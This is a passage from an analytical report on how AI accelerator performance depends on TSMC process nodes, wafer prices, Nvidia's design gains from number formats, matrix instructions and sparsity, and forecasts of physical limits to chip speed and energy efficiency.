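The voltage loss equals current times resistance, so it is largest in chips that use a lot of power. Suppose an accelerator uses 1,000 watts at 0.8 volts. It draws 1,250 amperes, so a resistance of only 40 millionths of an ohm lowers the voltage by 0.05 volts. To compensate, the designer has to raise the supply voltage by about 6%, which increases the chip's power use by about 13% because power grows with the square of the voltage.

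TSMC's A16 process moves the power wires to the back of the wafer and connects them directly to the transistors through vertical contacts, a design TSMC calls Super Power Rail. This shortens the current's path and leaves more room for signal wires on the front. Phone chips draw much less current than AI chips, which helps explain why TSMC reserves the technology for its AI track.

TSMC described A16 in more detail at a technical symposium in 2026 but disclosed no transistor dimensions. In *TSMCのA16プロセスの詳細が判明! 性能向上の主因はトランジスタではなく裏面電源供給(SPR)にあり?*, 大原 (2026) infers from the small gain in density that TSMC left the front wiring largely as it was at 2 nm. He suggests that most of the performance improvement comes from the backside power supply and little from the transistors. TecnoAndroid notes that nobody has yet independently measured the gains TSMC claims.

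If his interpretation is correct, hardly any of A16's improvement to accelerators will come from smaller transistors. But a manufacturer can move the power wires to the back only once, so the gains in later nodes have to come from other changes. Zhang said that TSMC must now shrink the wiring on the back along with the circuits on the front to get the full density benefit in A12.

### Wafer prices and the price of a transistor

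Chip designers pay TSMC by the wafer, the silicon disc on which it makes many chips at once. TSMC doesn't comment on its prices, so published figures are estimates. The News International reports an estimate of $45,000 per A14 wafer and cites the trade publication Digitimes for a price near $30,000 per 2 nm wafer. Both figures are second-hand, and TSMC won't sell A14 wafers in volume until 2028.

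If they are right, the price per wafer will rise by half while logic density rises by 23%:

change in price per transistor = 1.5 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 1.22

Each transistor would cost about 22% more, or 25% more if chip density is the better measure. Over three years, that is 7 to 8% a year. This assumes that the same share of chips works on both nodes.

The result depends heavily on the estimated price of an A14 wafer. At $40,000 a wafer, the price per transistor would rise by only 8%, and below about $37,000 it would fall. The cost of a billion transistors also rises in Ben Bajarin's separate model, roughly doubling between 5 nm and A16, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

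This increase would have a small direct effect on the price of an accelerator. A standard wafer holds roughly 60 chips of 800 square millimetres, about the size of Nvidia's A100. If half of them worked, each working chip would cost about $1,000 at $30,000 a wafer and $1,500 at $45,000. An H100 sells for about $30,000, so an extra $500 would add less than 2% to its price. The effect could be larger if each supplier adds its usual percentage margin to the higher cost, or if designers make up for slow density growth by using more silicon per accelerator.

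### Rising costs and pricing power

TSMC also plans to charge more for nodes it already sells. According to a Nikkei Asia report, summarized by Reuters in CNA's *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10% in 2027*, base prices will rise by 5 to 10% to offset the cost of materials, equipment and overseas factories. A TSMC spokesperson described the company's pricing as "strategic, not opportunistic". Sims, in *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*, adds that TSMC might charge a further 10 to 15% for orders that exceed customers' forecasts.

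By November the reported increases were larger. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported that contract manufacturers had begun notifying Taiwanese chip designers of increases of 10% to more than 20%. The research firm TrendForce forecast rises of 5 to 20% across the industry and attributed them to manufacturing costs and to AI demand keeping capacity tight.

TSMC's accounts help to separate the two causes. In the second quarter of 2026 the company reported a gross margin of 67.7%, so production costs were about 32% of revenue. At that average margin, a 5% price rise would cover a 15% increase in production costs without reducing TSMC's profit per wafer, and a 10% rise would cover a 31% increase. Unless costs are rising that fast, TSMC is also raising prices because its customers have few alternatives.

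The pattern of the price increases also suggests that supply is scarce. A surcharge on unexpected orders reflects scarcity, since a wafer costs about the same to make whether or not the customer forecast the order. TSMC also plans increases of up to 10% on its 28 nm, 16 nm and 12 nm processes. These have been in production for years, so the difficulty of making smaller transistors can't explain their higher prices.

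Some of the increase reflects TSMC's own higher costs, though. TSMC expects early production of 2 nm chips to lower its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026, and its overseas factories to lower it by 2 to 3 points at first and 3 to 4 later. TSMC is also charging less than customers would be willing to pay. Wei said in June that he would like to raise prices but would avoid abrupt increases like those some memory makers had imposed.

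Shortages can end as new factories open. TSMC has raised its 2026 investment budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, and it is converting 5 nm equipment to make scarce 3 nm chips. The cost of more complex manufacturing will remain after supply catches up. The wafer price of each new node relative to its density is therefore a better guide to the 2030s than the 2027 price rises, which reflect a temporary shortage. The estimates for A14 suggest that transistors will become moderately more expensive.

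## Why Nvidia's chips improved faster than the transistors they are made of

TSMC's transistors now improve slowly, but an accelerator's speed also depends on how its designers use them. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has broken down the gains in the company's AI chips by cause and credits only a small part to manufacturing. If he is right, accelerators could keep improving quickly while progress in process nodes slows, and the second link of the cadence model would be weak.

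### Dally's breakdown

Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a talk at the Hot Chips conference, compared Nvidia's chips from the K20X of 2012 to the H100. Peak speed in inference (running a trained model) rose from 3.94 trillion to 4,000 trillion operations per second, about 1,000-fold in ten years. Dally (2026), in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, extended the comparison to Nvidia's Blackwell generation and reported a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years.

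| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | Share of the rise | K20X to Blackwell | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 40% | 32× | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 37% | about 13× | 30% |
| Process nodes | 2.5× | 13% | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% | 2× | 8% |
| Two dies per package | – | – | 2× | 8% |
| Total | 1,000× | | 5,000× | |

The factors multiply (16 × 12.5 × 2.5 × 2 = 1,000), so each factor's share of the gain is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of 1,000. For process nodes, this is log 2.5 ÷ log 1,000 = 0.133, or about 13%. Dally gave no figure for instructions in the later talk, but the other factors imply a factor of about 13.

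Journalists call this trend Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to the newsletter The Chip Letter, Huang spoke of a "new law" in 2018, when Nvidia's GPUs had sped up molecular simulations 25-fold in five years. A Wall Street Journal column popularised the name in 2020 and defined the law as AI performance more than doubling every two years. But the data Dally supplied for the column showed a 317-fold gain in seven and a half years, which means performance more than doubled every year.

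### Smaller numbers

A circuit multiplies two binary numbers much as a person does long multiplication. It combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other and adds up the results. A 32-bit multiplier handles 32 × 32 = 1,024 such combinations and a 16-bit multiplier only 256, so halving the bits cuts the work to about a quarter.

In Dally's figures for circuits made at 45 nm, a 32-bit floating-point multiplier takes up 7,700 square micrometres and uses 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per multiplication. A 16-bit one takes up 1,640 square micrometres and uses 1.1 picojoules. An 8-bit integer multiplier takes up 282 square micrometres and uses 0.2 picojoules, so 27 of them could fit in the space of one 32-bit multiplier.

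Only part of this saving turns into speed. Nvidia's chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the products in 32 bits, to keep rounding errors from accumulating. The energy needed to move data also falls only in proportion to the number of bits. Reading a 32-bit number from memory outside the chip takes 640 picojoules, over 170 times as much as multiplying it. On the H100, going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles peak speed instead of quadrupling it.

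Using fewer bits per number relieves a memory bandwidth bottleneck that denser transistors leave in place. Epoch AI found that the memory bandwidth of AI chips doubles about every 4.1 years, while their computing speed doubles every 2.3 years. Halving the bits per number lets the same memory deliver twice as many numbers per second.

Using fewer bits per number reduces accuracy. A 4-bit format has only 16 possible values, and if they are evenly spaced, rounding can change a small number by up to a third. A 4-bit floating-point format spaces its values more closely near zero, where most of a neural network's numbers lie, and Dally gives its worst error as 13%. Blackwell's 4-bit format, NVFP4, also gives every group of 16 numbers its own scale and cuts off rare extreme values, so that the 16 available values cover the common range more finely. Each scale takes 8 bits, so each number takes up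 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits on average. Dally claims that the format is nearly as accurate as a 6-bit one.

The design of a number format can matter as much as its size. Boonstra (2025), of the chip-design company Synopsys, reports that converting the language model Mistral-7B from 16-bit to 8-bit floating point raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.3%. Converting it to 8-bit integers raised perplexity by 83%. Hardware support matters too. In tests by SemiAnalysis, running the Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 language models on a Blackwell chip cost 2.45 to 2.74 times as much in 4-bit integers as in NVFP4, for which the chip has dedicated circuits.

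### Matrix instructions

Before a processor calculates anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. Dally estimates that this takes about 30 picojoules on a GPU, adjusted to 45 nm, no matter how much arithmetic the instruction then performs.

| Instruction (16-bit) | Operations | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Overhead as share of total | Total per operation (pJ) |
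|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and addition | 2 | 1.5 | 30 | 95% | 15.8 |
| Four multiplications and additions | 8 | 6 | 30 | 83% | 4.5 |
| Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices | 128 | 110 | 30 | 21% | 1.1 |

The matrix instruction uses 14 times less energy per operation than the simplest instruction, close to the factor of 12.5 that Dally credits to complex instructions. Heat limits how much a modern chip can do at once, so the chip can do more operations if each one uses less energy. Nvidia introduced the matrix instruction with its V100 chip in 2017 and calls the circuits that carry it out "tensor cores".

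### Skipped zeros and joined dies

Many of a trained network's weights, the numbers it learns, are close to zero and contribute little to the result. Dally and a colleague showed in 2015 that most of them can be set to zero without any loss of accuracy. Dally then spent years trying to design hardware that runs faster by skipping the zeros. Zeros in random places disrupt the regular flow of data that makes matrix hardware fast. He says several of his published designs were bad ideas.

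Structured sparsity, which Nvidia has offered since the A100 of 2020, solves the problem by requiring at least two weights in every group of four to be zero. Developers train the model normally, set the smallest weights to zero and then train it a little more so that the remaining weights compensate. The chip stores only the non-zero weights and their positions. It skips the zeros, which halves the number of multiplications, and Nvidia counts this as twice the speed.

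Blackwell's last factor of two comes from putting two dies (pieces of silicon) in what Nvidia sells as one GPU. Each die is about as large as a lithography machine can expose at once. Dally admitted that Nvidia "kind of cheated a little bit" by counting the two dies as one GPU, and said the gain is really 2,500-fold.

Dividing a design into smaller dies can save money, because each defect then ruins less silicon. If half of all 800-square-millimetre dies work and defects fall at random, about 71% of 400-square-millimetre dies will work (√0.5 = 0.71), so a wafer yields 41% more usable silicon. *Monad* (2023), a study of multi-die accelerators, notes that the connections between dies take extra area and energy, and that wires in a package can't match those on a chip. Nvidia, however, joined two full-sized dies rather than dividing a large one. This speeds up communication between them but roughly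 doubles the silicon the buyer has to pay for, so it does little for price-performance.

### Peak speed and training speed

Dally's chart exaggerates the gain for training because it compares 32-bit arithmetic on the K20X with 8-bit sparse arithmetic on the H100. Nvidia's sparsity method starts from an already trained model, so it does not speed up the main training run. Without sparsity, the H100's peak speed is 2,000 trillion operations per second in 8-bit formats and 990 trillion in 16-bit formats. Moving from 32-bit training on a K20X to 16-bit training on an H100 therefore raises peak speed by a factor of about 250.

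Actual programs speed up by less than the chart shows. On the chart, the A100 is ten times as fast as the V100, but *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, measured speedups of 1.2 to 2.2 times on six applications from MLPerf, a standard set of AI benchmarks. Part of the gap arises because the chart uses 16-bit dense arithmetic for the V100 and 8-bit sparse arithmetic for the A100. At 16 bits without sparsity, the A100's peak speed is only 2.5 times the V100's. Much of the remaining difference comes from memory, because faster arithmetic doesn't help a program that is waiting for data.

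Peak speed can also understate progress, because better software can make the same chip train faster. Nvidia's MLPerf results showed training up to 6.7 times as fast on the H100 as in the A100's first submission two and a half years earlier. Better software alone had made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast over that period. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

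### How much the transistors contributed

Like the K20X, the H100 can do ordinary 32-bit arithmetic without matrix instructions or sparsity. In Epoch AI's data, it performs 67 trillion of these operations per second, 17 times the K20X's 3.9 trillion. New formats and matrix instructions can't explain that gain. Dividing it by Dally's process factor of 2.5 leaves a factor of about 7. His breakdown has to attribute that factor to formats and instructions, even though ordinary arithmetic gained it without using either.

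The discrepancy probably comes from how Dally measures the contribution of process nodes. He said in Singapore that he used performance per watt, which reflects how much less energy each transistor uses but not how many more fit on the chip. *Defying Moore* estimates that a circuit at 5 nm needs about a fifth of the area it does at 16 nm. That leaves room for roughly five times as many arithmetic units, and a matrix instruction needs many units working at once. Performance per watt also excludes any gain from drawing more power, and the H100 draws up to 700 watts.

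Attributing the whole 17-fold gain to transistors, chip size and power raises their share of the thousandfold rise from 13% to 41%. This is an upper estimate, because better design must account for some of the 17-fold gain. On the same assumption, their share of the 250-fold gain in 16-bit training is about half. This fits an analysis by Epoch AI, in which tensor cores and new formats account for about half of the improvement since they were introduced.

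Nvidia has an interest in the lower figure. Its competitors can also buy wafers from TSMC, but they can't buy Nvidia's designs, so the company looks stronger if design produced the gains. *Defying Moore*, however, also finds a small role for process nodes. Its model divides a program's running time into parts that depend on arithmetic, memory bandwidth and delays, and then speeds up each part separately. For a workload typical of language models, a move from 12 nm to 3 nm makes arithmetic 14.5 times as fast, leaves bandwidth unchanged and cuts delays by a factor of about 2.6:

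speedup = 1 ÷ (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

The article contrasts this with the eightfold gain that Moore's law would traditionally suggest over three nodes. But slow memory would limit a 14.5-fold gain in arithmetic from better design just as much. The model shows that arithmetic is only part of the work, not that design matters more than transistors.

Comparing chips using a single number format avoids most of these problems. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that 16-bit speed rose by 36% a year. He credits both manufacturing, including higher transistor counts, and specialised design. The rate depends on which chips are included, and a version of the analysis quoted in The Chip Letter gives 32%. Both rates are a little below the 41% a year of classic Moore's law and far below the yearly doubling on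 Dally's chart.

The most recent chips have fallen below this trend. In Epoch AI's data, Blackwell's B200 performs 2,200 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That is 1,100 trillion per die, only 11% more than the H100. The B300 of August 2025 reaches 1,250 trillion per die, 26% more than the H100 after three years, or about 8% a year. Nvidia made all three on closely related processes of the 5 nm class. Nvidia could have included more 16-bit units if it hadn't also wanted 4-bit ones, so 8% understates what its designers could have achieved. Even so, the speed of each die at a fixed number format hardly changed while the transistors stayed nearly the same. This is the best evidence for the second link of the cadence model.

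### The Accelerator Wall

*The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) predicted such a slowdown before the H100 existed. It argued that specialised chips depend on better transistors almost as much as ordinary processors do. Designers can arrange a calculation on a given number of transistors in only so many ways, so once they have found the good ones, further gains require more or better transistors.

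To test this, they collected the datasheets of 1,612 general-purpose processors and 1,001 GPUs and estimated how fast a chip should be from its node, size, clock rate and power. They then defined a measure of design quality:

chip specialization return = total gain ÷ gain expected from the transistors

A return of 1 means a new chip is faster only because its transistors are better or more numerous. Chips for mining Bitcoin improved 510-fold, but transistors accounted for a factor of 307, so the return was 1.7 (510 divided by 307). Over several generations, GPUs became up to 16 times as fast at drawing video-game frames, but their return was only 1.0 to 1.6. The fastest video decoders had a return below 1.

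Neural networks were the exception, with returns of up to 6 on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can rearrange. The engineers attributed these returns to the field's youth and expected the gains to level off. In a blog post for SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, they wrote that "optimization gains are non-recurring". Assuming that 5 nm would be the last node, they projected that neural-network chips of this kind would become only 2.1 to 3.4 times faster.

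Their assumption about the last node was wrong, as TSMC now makes 2 nm chips. Nvidia's chart has also risen 160-fold since the V100 of 2017. That doesn't refute the projection, which concerned a different kind of chip, but it does show that their limit leaves out a lot. Their measure can separate the causes. The V100 and the H100 are both single dies of roughly 800 square millimetres, and both use matrix instructions. At 16 bits without sparsity, the H100 is 7.9 times as fast. According to *Defying Moore*, moving from 12 nm to 5 nm fits 4.5 times as many transistors into the same area and makes each about twice as fast, which would allow a gain of up to 8.9. The specialization return is then:

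7.9 ÷ 8.9 ≈ 0.9

This estimate is rough because heat keeps chips from using the full speed of their transistors. But it suggests that once Nvidia had matrix instructions, the 16-bit speed of its chips grew no faster than their transistors improved. Nvidia got past this limit by using fewer bits, fewer multiplications and more silicon. Fuchs and Wentzlaff had recommended combining dies in a package as a way forward.

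*Defying Moore* is more optimistic about design. It describes Galileo, a specialised AI chip that, made at 12 nm, would outperform both the A100 and the H100. Part of the advantage comes from leaving out circuits that AI doesn't need, such as those for 64-bit arithmetic. The result comes from modelling, not a working chip. If it is correct, Nvidia's designs still have room for improvement, but the gain from removing unnecessary circuits can't be repeated.

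### Which gains Nvidia can repeat

Smaller number formats have contributed most, but they are approaching a limit. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. If each halving doubles peak speed, as the step from 16 to 8 bits did on the H100, the two together would raise it by a factor of 4. Memory use would fall by only a factor of 3, from 4.5 bits per number to 1.5, if the scale factors stored with the numbers still take up half a bit per number.

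Dally expects Nvidia to go well below 4 bits per value, and notes that clever coding can bring the average below one bit. But he concedes that the easy reductions have already been made. A 2-bit number has only four possible values, so it will be much harder to keep the accuracy that scale factors and clipping recovered at 4 bits.

Complex instructions can bring almost no further gains. Dally puts the overhead on current GPUs at about 11%. If that is a share of the total energy, eliminating it would improve efficiency by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.89, or 1.12. Sparsity could double speed again if models tolerated only one non-zero weight in every four, and Dally lists lower densities among Nvidia's research directions. Packages will hold more dies, since TSMC plans room for about ten by 2028, but the buyer pays for each one.

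Suppose that all of these gains except extra dies arrive over the next ten years:

4 × 1.12 × 2 ≈ 9, or about 25% a year

The same three sources contributed a factor of 400 between the K20X and the H100. If process nodes add the 10 to 13% a year in energy efficiency that TSMC's roadmap implies, peak inference speed per die would grow by 37 to 41% a year, compared with about 100% a year in the decade Dally described. Even that estimate assumes that models work with 1-bit numbers. But Merritt reports in *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on Nvidia's blog, that Dally expects the trend to continue despite diminishing gains from Moore's law. The Chip Letter proposes a weaker version of Huang's law, in which AI chips improve faster than Moore's law but by less each year.

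Training can still gain more from small number formats than inference can, because it has been slower to adopt them. A training run repeatedly calculates how much to adjust each weight, and these adjustments can include extreme values. Nvidia explains in its developer guidance that 8-bit floating point handles such a wide range well, while 8-bit integers often don't. According to Boonstra, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model mostly in 8 bits but kept critical parts of the calculation at 16 or 32 bits. It also gave each small block of numbers its own scale.

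Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) examined the formats that developers used to train notable AI models. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, so 4-bit training will become common around 2027 or 2028 if it follows the same course. Dally bases his accuracy claims for NVFP4 on how closely the format represents a network's numbers, which doesn't establish that a large model will train reliably in it. Developers who still train in 16 bits could increase peak speed by a factor of 4 or more by moving to 4 bits on chips that Nvidia already sells. This could delay the effect of slower transistor improvement on those developers by several years.

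## Forecasts of when physical limits will stop chip progress

Number formats can be halved only a few more times, after which accelerators will depend more heavily on better transistors. Several researchers have tried to work out how much transistors can improve by estimating when chips will reach a physical limit, such as the size of a silicon atom or the energy needed to store a bit reliably.

An estimate of the physical limit doesn't by itself give a forecast for any particular year, because the forecast also depends on how fast progress approaches that limit. A technology can have room for a hundredfold improvement and still improve by only 7% a year.

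### A plateau forecast from 1,948 GPUs

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, a 2022 report by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, forecasts that GPUs will stop getting faster at some point between 2027 and 2035. It uses data on 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021. Out of 21 candidate features, such as clock rate and memory size, they kept two: the number of cores (the small units that do the arithmetic) and the process size, which is the node name in nanometres. A regression then gave this relation:

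log₁₀(speed) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size)

Speed here means 32-bit FLOP/s without matrix instructions. A chip with 10,000 cores at 5 nm should reach roughly 30 trillion FLOP/s. Doubling the cores raises speed 1.9-fold, while halving the process size without adding cores raises it only 1.3-fold. The number of cores alone explains 93.6% of the variation in speed, and adding process size brings this to 95.0%. Process size matters to the forecast mainly because smaller transistors leave room for more cores.

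Hobbhahn and Besiroglu extended two trends in the data, 29% annual growth in the number of cores and a 14% annual reduction in process size, until the trends reached two limits. The first limit is transistor size, for which they set a floor near 0.7 nm. That is the channel width of a prototype transistor from 2020 and not much more than the width of a silicon atom. Because shrinking might stop before that floor, they drew the limit at random from a distribution with a median of 1.5 nm and nearly all its weight below 3 nm.

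After transistors stop shrinking, designers can still fit in more cores by building each one from fewer transistors. The second limit is how few transistors a core can have. The lowest figure for any GPU in the data was 600,000 transistors per core, and the lowest for a GPU used for machine learning was about 2.4 million. The forecast's limits mostly lie around or between these figures.

In each of 1,000 runs of the calculation, growth in GPU speed slows when transistors stop shrinking and ends when cores can't get any simpler. For the fastest GPUs, the median date is 2030 for the slowdown and 2033 for the end of growth, with speed leveling off between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

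The estimated height of this plateau depends on past GPU trends as well as physics. For the typical GPU, the same method gives median dates of 2034 and 2039 and a plateau of 3 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. This ceiling is higher than the one for the fastest GPUs because typical GPUs had been improving faster. A typical GPU can't actually have a higher ceiling than the fastest one, and Hobbhahn and Besiroglu consider the result for typical GPUs an overestimate.

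### Node names and a floor in nanometres

The regression treats node names as sizes. According to an appendix to the report, process size "seems to be a made-up term", but using it is justified because it closely followed the smallest dimension of the transistor in the past.

The names have since moved well ahead of the transistors. If "2 nm" and "1.4 nm" were measurements, TSMC's A14 node would be twice as dense as its 2 nm node:

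(2 ÷ 1.4)² ≈ 2.0

TSMC claims a gain of about 1.2. If the name A14 literally meant 1.4 nm, the node would also be below the median floor of 1.5 nm, and shrinking would more likely than not have ended by 2028. Yet TSMC plans two more nodes for 2029.

The floor applies to the thinnest part of a transistor, but the number of transistors on a chip depends on the spacing between them. A forecast based on transistors per square millimetre would avoid both problems. It would show slower progress than the node names suggest, and that progress would probably end later.

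Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also note that their model assumes transistors keep shrinking at the pace of the previous 15 years, although research may become too expensive to sustain it. Slower shrinking would postpone the plateau, but chips would be slower than forecast in the years before it. They leave out stacking transistors in layers, which could raise the plateau, and don't model heat separately, which could lower it. They also assume that AI programs can use many times more cores.

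The report does not forecast prices either. It assumes constant prices and three years of use, and converts the plateau into 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar. That range appears to be the output of a whole chip, mistakenly given as the output per dollar, because a chip running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s performs about 10²² FLOP in three years. If the chip costs $10,000, a dollar buys only 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

### The plateau and Nvidia's Rubin

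Nvidia's newest accelerator, Rubin, is already within the forecast range. According to Nvidia's specifications, it can perform 130 trillion (1.3 × 10¹⁴) 32-bit operations per second without matrix units, up from 67 trillion for the H100 of 2022. The fastest GPUs in the 2022 data had doubled in speed every 2.7 years. At that rate, the H100's successor in 2026 would have reached about 190 trillion.

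Rubin also contains two dies, so each die performs 65 trillion operations per second, slightly fewer than the H100's single die. By the report's measure, die speed has not increased in four years, and this stall began well before the forecast date.

This doesn't confirm the forecast, because the growth stopped when Nvidia used the silicon for other circuits, not because of a physical limit. The forecast excluded the chip's matrix units, which do most of the computation in AI. With them, Rubin performs 4,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 35,000 trillion at 4 bits, about 30 and 270 times its plain 32-bit speed. Both figures are above the top of the forecast plateau. The H100, at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, had almost reached the top in the year the report came out.

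Measured growth in GPU speed is considerably faster when matrix units are included. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) count matrix operations together with ordinary ones for the company's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. They find that 32-bit speed doubled every 1.67 years (51% a year) and 16-bit speed every 1.43 years (62% a year). The 2022 report's trend for the fastest GPUs was 29% a year.

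The higher rates describe what AI developers could buy, but they include a one-time gain from the introduction of matrix units. They are also a poor guide to physical limits, because a chip's speed in any one number format depends on how much of its area designers give to that format. In the same data, 64-bit speed, which matters for scientific computing but little for AI, doubled only every 2.05 to 3.79 years.

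Rubin continues the shift towards smaller number formats. According to SemiAnalysis, it is about 3.5 times as fast as the previous generation's GB200 at 4 and 8 bits, but only about 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits. A limit on energy is therefore more useful for forecasting than a limit on speed in one format, because every operation uses energy, whichever circuit performs it.

### Where a chip loses energy

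*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the maximum number of operations a CMOS chip could perform per joule. CMOS is the transistor technology used in practically all current processors. The estimate is for 4-bit arithmetic because it gives the most operations per joule.

A chip loses energy whenever a transistor switches, because the circuit drains the charge held on the transistor's gate and the stored energy turns into heat. Landauer's principle sets a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for erasing one bit at room temperature. A transistor working close to that minimum would often flip by accident, because random thermal motion carries about as much energy as the signal. Reliable switching needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the minimum.

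The number of switches matters as much as the energy of each. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and roughly a tenth of them switch in a given operation, so each operation takes at least 30 switches. A real chip also needs circuits to control the multiplier, and Ho and colleagues allow for up to 3,000 switches.

The chip also has to charge the wires that carry a signal from one transistor to the next. This energy depends on the wires' capacitance and on the voltage:

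energy in wires = capacitance per metre × length × number of wires × voltage²

Wire capacitance per metre has barely changed since 2007. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signal, and the insulating materials that would lower capacitance tend to be brittle. Shorter wires help, but they require transistors to be closer together.

Lowering the voltage would save the most energy because the energy used in the wires is proportional to the square of the voltage. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts, so running them at 0.1 volts would cut that energy by a factor of 49. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but at that voltage it passes at most four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use up the saving.

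Ho and colleagues give a range for each quantity. The middle values below are geometric means, the natural midpoint when a range covers several factors of ten.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |
| Switches, and wires charged, per operation | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Capacitance of wires, per metre | 20 pF | 200 pF | 63 pF |
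| Length of each wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

At the middle values, switching takes about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and the wires take about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, which together allow roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. The paper's own estimate, from a simulation that draws values at random from the ranges, is about half that, 4.7 × 10¹⁵. It is lower because a large value for either loss dominates the total, and a small value for the other can't offset it.

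Transistors also leak a little current when they are off. Ho and colleagues leave this out after checking its size. A chip with as many transistors as the H100 would lose 520 watts to leakage with an older type of transistor, but only about a hundredth of a watt with the current type.

### How the estimate reaches 207-fold

The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule at 16 bits. To compare it with their 4-bit limit, Ho and colleagues assume that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation costs 16 times as much as a 4-bit one:

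4.7 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 16 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule

In this forecast, there is an even chance that efficiency gains will end by the time chips reach about 207 times the H100's efficiency. The standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the limit lies between 40 and 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) find a gap of roughly the same size. In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, they calculate that a state-of-the-art transistor uses 30 to 50 attojoules (10⁻¹⁸ joules) per switch, roughly a hundred times the minimum for reliable switching, which they put at about 0.4 attojoules. That minimum is within the range that Ho and colleagues use.

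They are less hopeful that ordinary digital chips can close the gap, because one multiplication and addition involves thousands of switches and the wiring between them. They recommend analogue circuits that would do the same work with a few transfers of charge. The 2023 estimate does not cover analogue circuits or reversible circuits, which would recover the stored energy instead of turning it into heat. If either became practical, chips could pass the limit.

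*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a much more pessimistic estimate. It puts the floor for CMOS at around 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation, which would leave room for only a sevenfold improvement on the H100 at 16 bits. It cites Ho and colleagues as a source, but their limit works out to about 3.4 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation and 0.2 for a 4-bit one. Rubin is already below the 100-femtojoule floor, at about 51 femtojoules per 4-bit operation based on the power figure that Tom's Hardware reports. The floor could therefore apply only to larger formats.

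### How many years are left

The time left depends on how fast efficiency improves. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the rate in its title, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a page updated in 2026, still reports roughly 40%. At that rate a 207-fold gain takes about 16 years:

log 207 ÷ log 1.4 ≈ 16

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* reports that the efficiency of GPUs used in machine learning doubled more slowly, every three years. At that rate, a 207-fold gain, or 7.7 doublings, would take about 23 years. Starting from the H100's release in 2022, GPUs would reach the limit in 2045, or in 2038 at the faster rate.

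Rubin provides a more recent starting point. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* reports that it draws roughly 1.8 kilowatts, 0.4 more than its predecessor. At 16 bits this gives:

4 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 1,800 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹² operations per joule

The remaining gain is then about 132-fold. At 4 bits, Rubin performs 1.9 × 10¹³ operations per joule, which leaves a gain of about 242-fold. The results differ because the 2023 estimate assumes that going from 16 bits to 4 makes a chip 16 times as fast, while Rubin becomes only 8.75 times as fast.

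Rubin's 16-bit efficiency is only 57% higher than the H100's after four years, a gain of 12% a year. It barely exceeds the 2.1 × 10¹² that Epoch AI gave in 2024 for Meta's MTIA accelerator. Two years of 40% annual growth from that figure would have reached about 4 × 10¹². The 12% is a rough estimate, because another company's chip may have come closer to 4 × 10¹² and Rubin's power figure is guidance from before its release. But it is close to the 10 to 13% annual gain in energy efficiency that TSMC's planned nodes offer.

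| Gain per year | Source of the rate | Years to the limit from the H100 (207×) | Years to the limit from Rubin (132×) | Gain in the next five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Leading chips | 16 | 15 | 5.4× |
| 26% | GPUs for machine learning | 23 | 21 | 3.2× |
| 12% | H100 to Rubin, 16-bit | 47 | 43 | 1.8× |

Energy efficiency has improved much faster for developers who move to smaller number formats. Rubin's 4-bit operations use about a seventh of the energy of the H100's 8-bit operations, an improvement of around 60% a year. Once developers settle on a format, the bottom row of the table is a better guide to future gains, unless designers find other ways to save energy.

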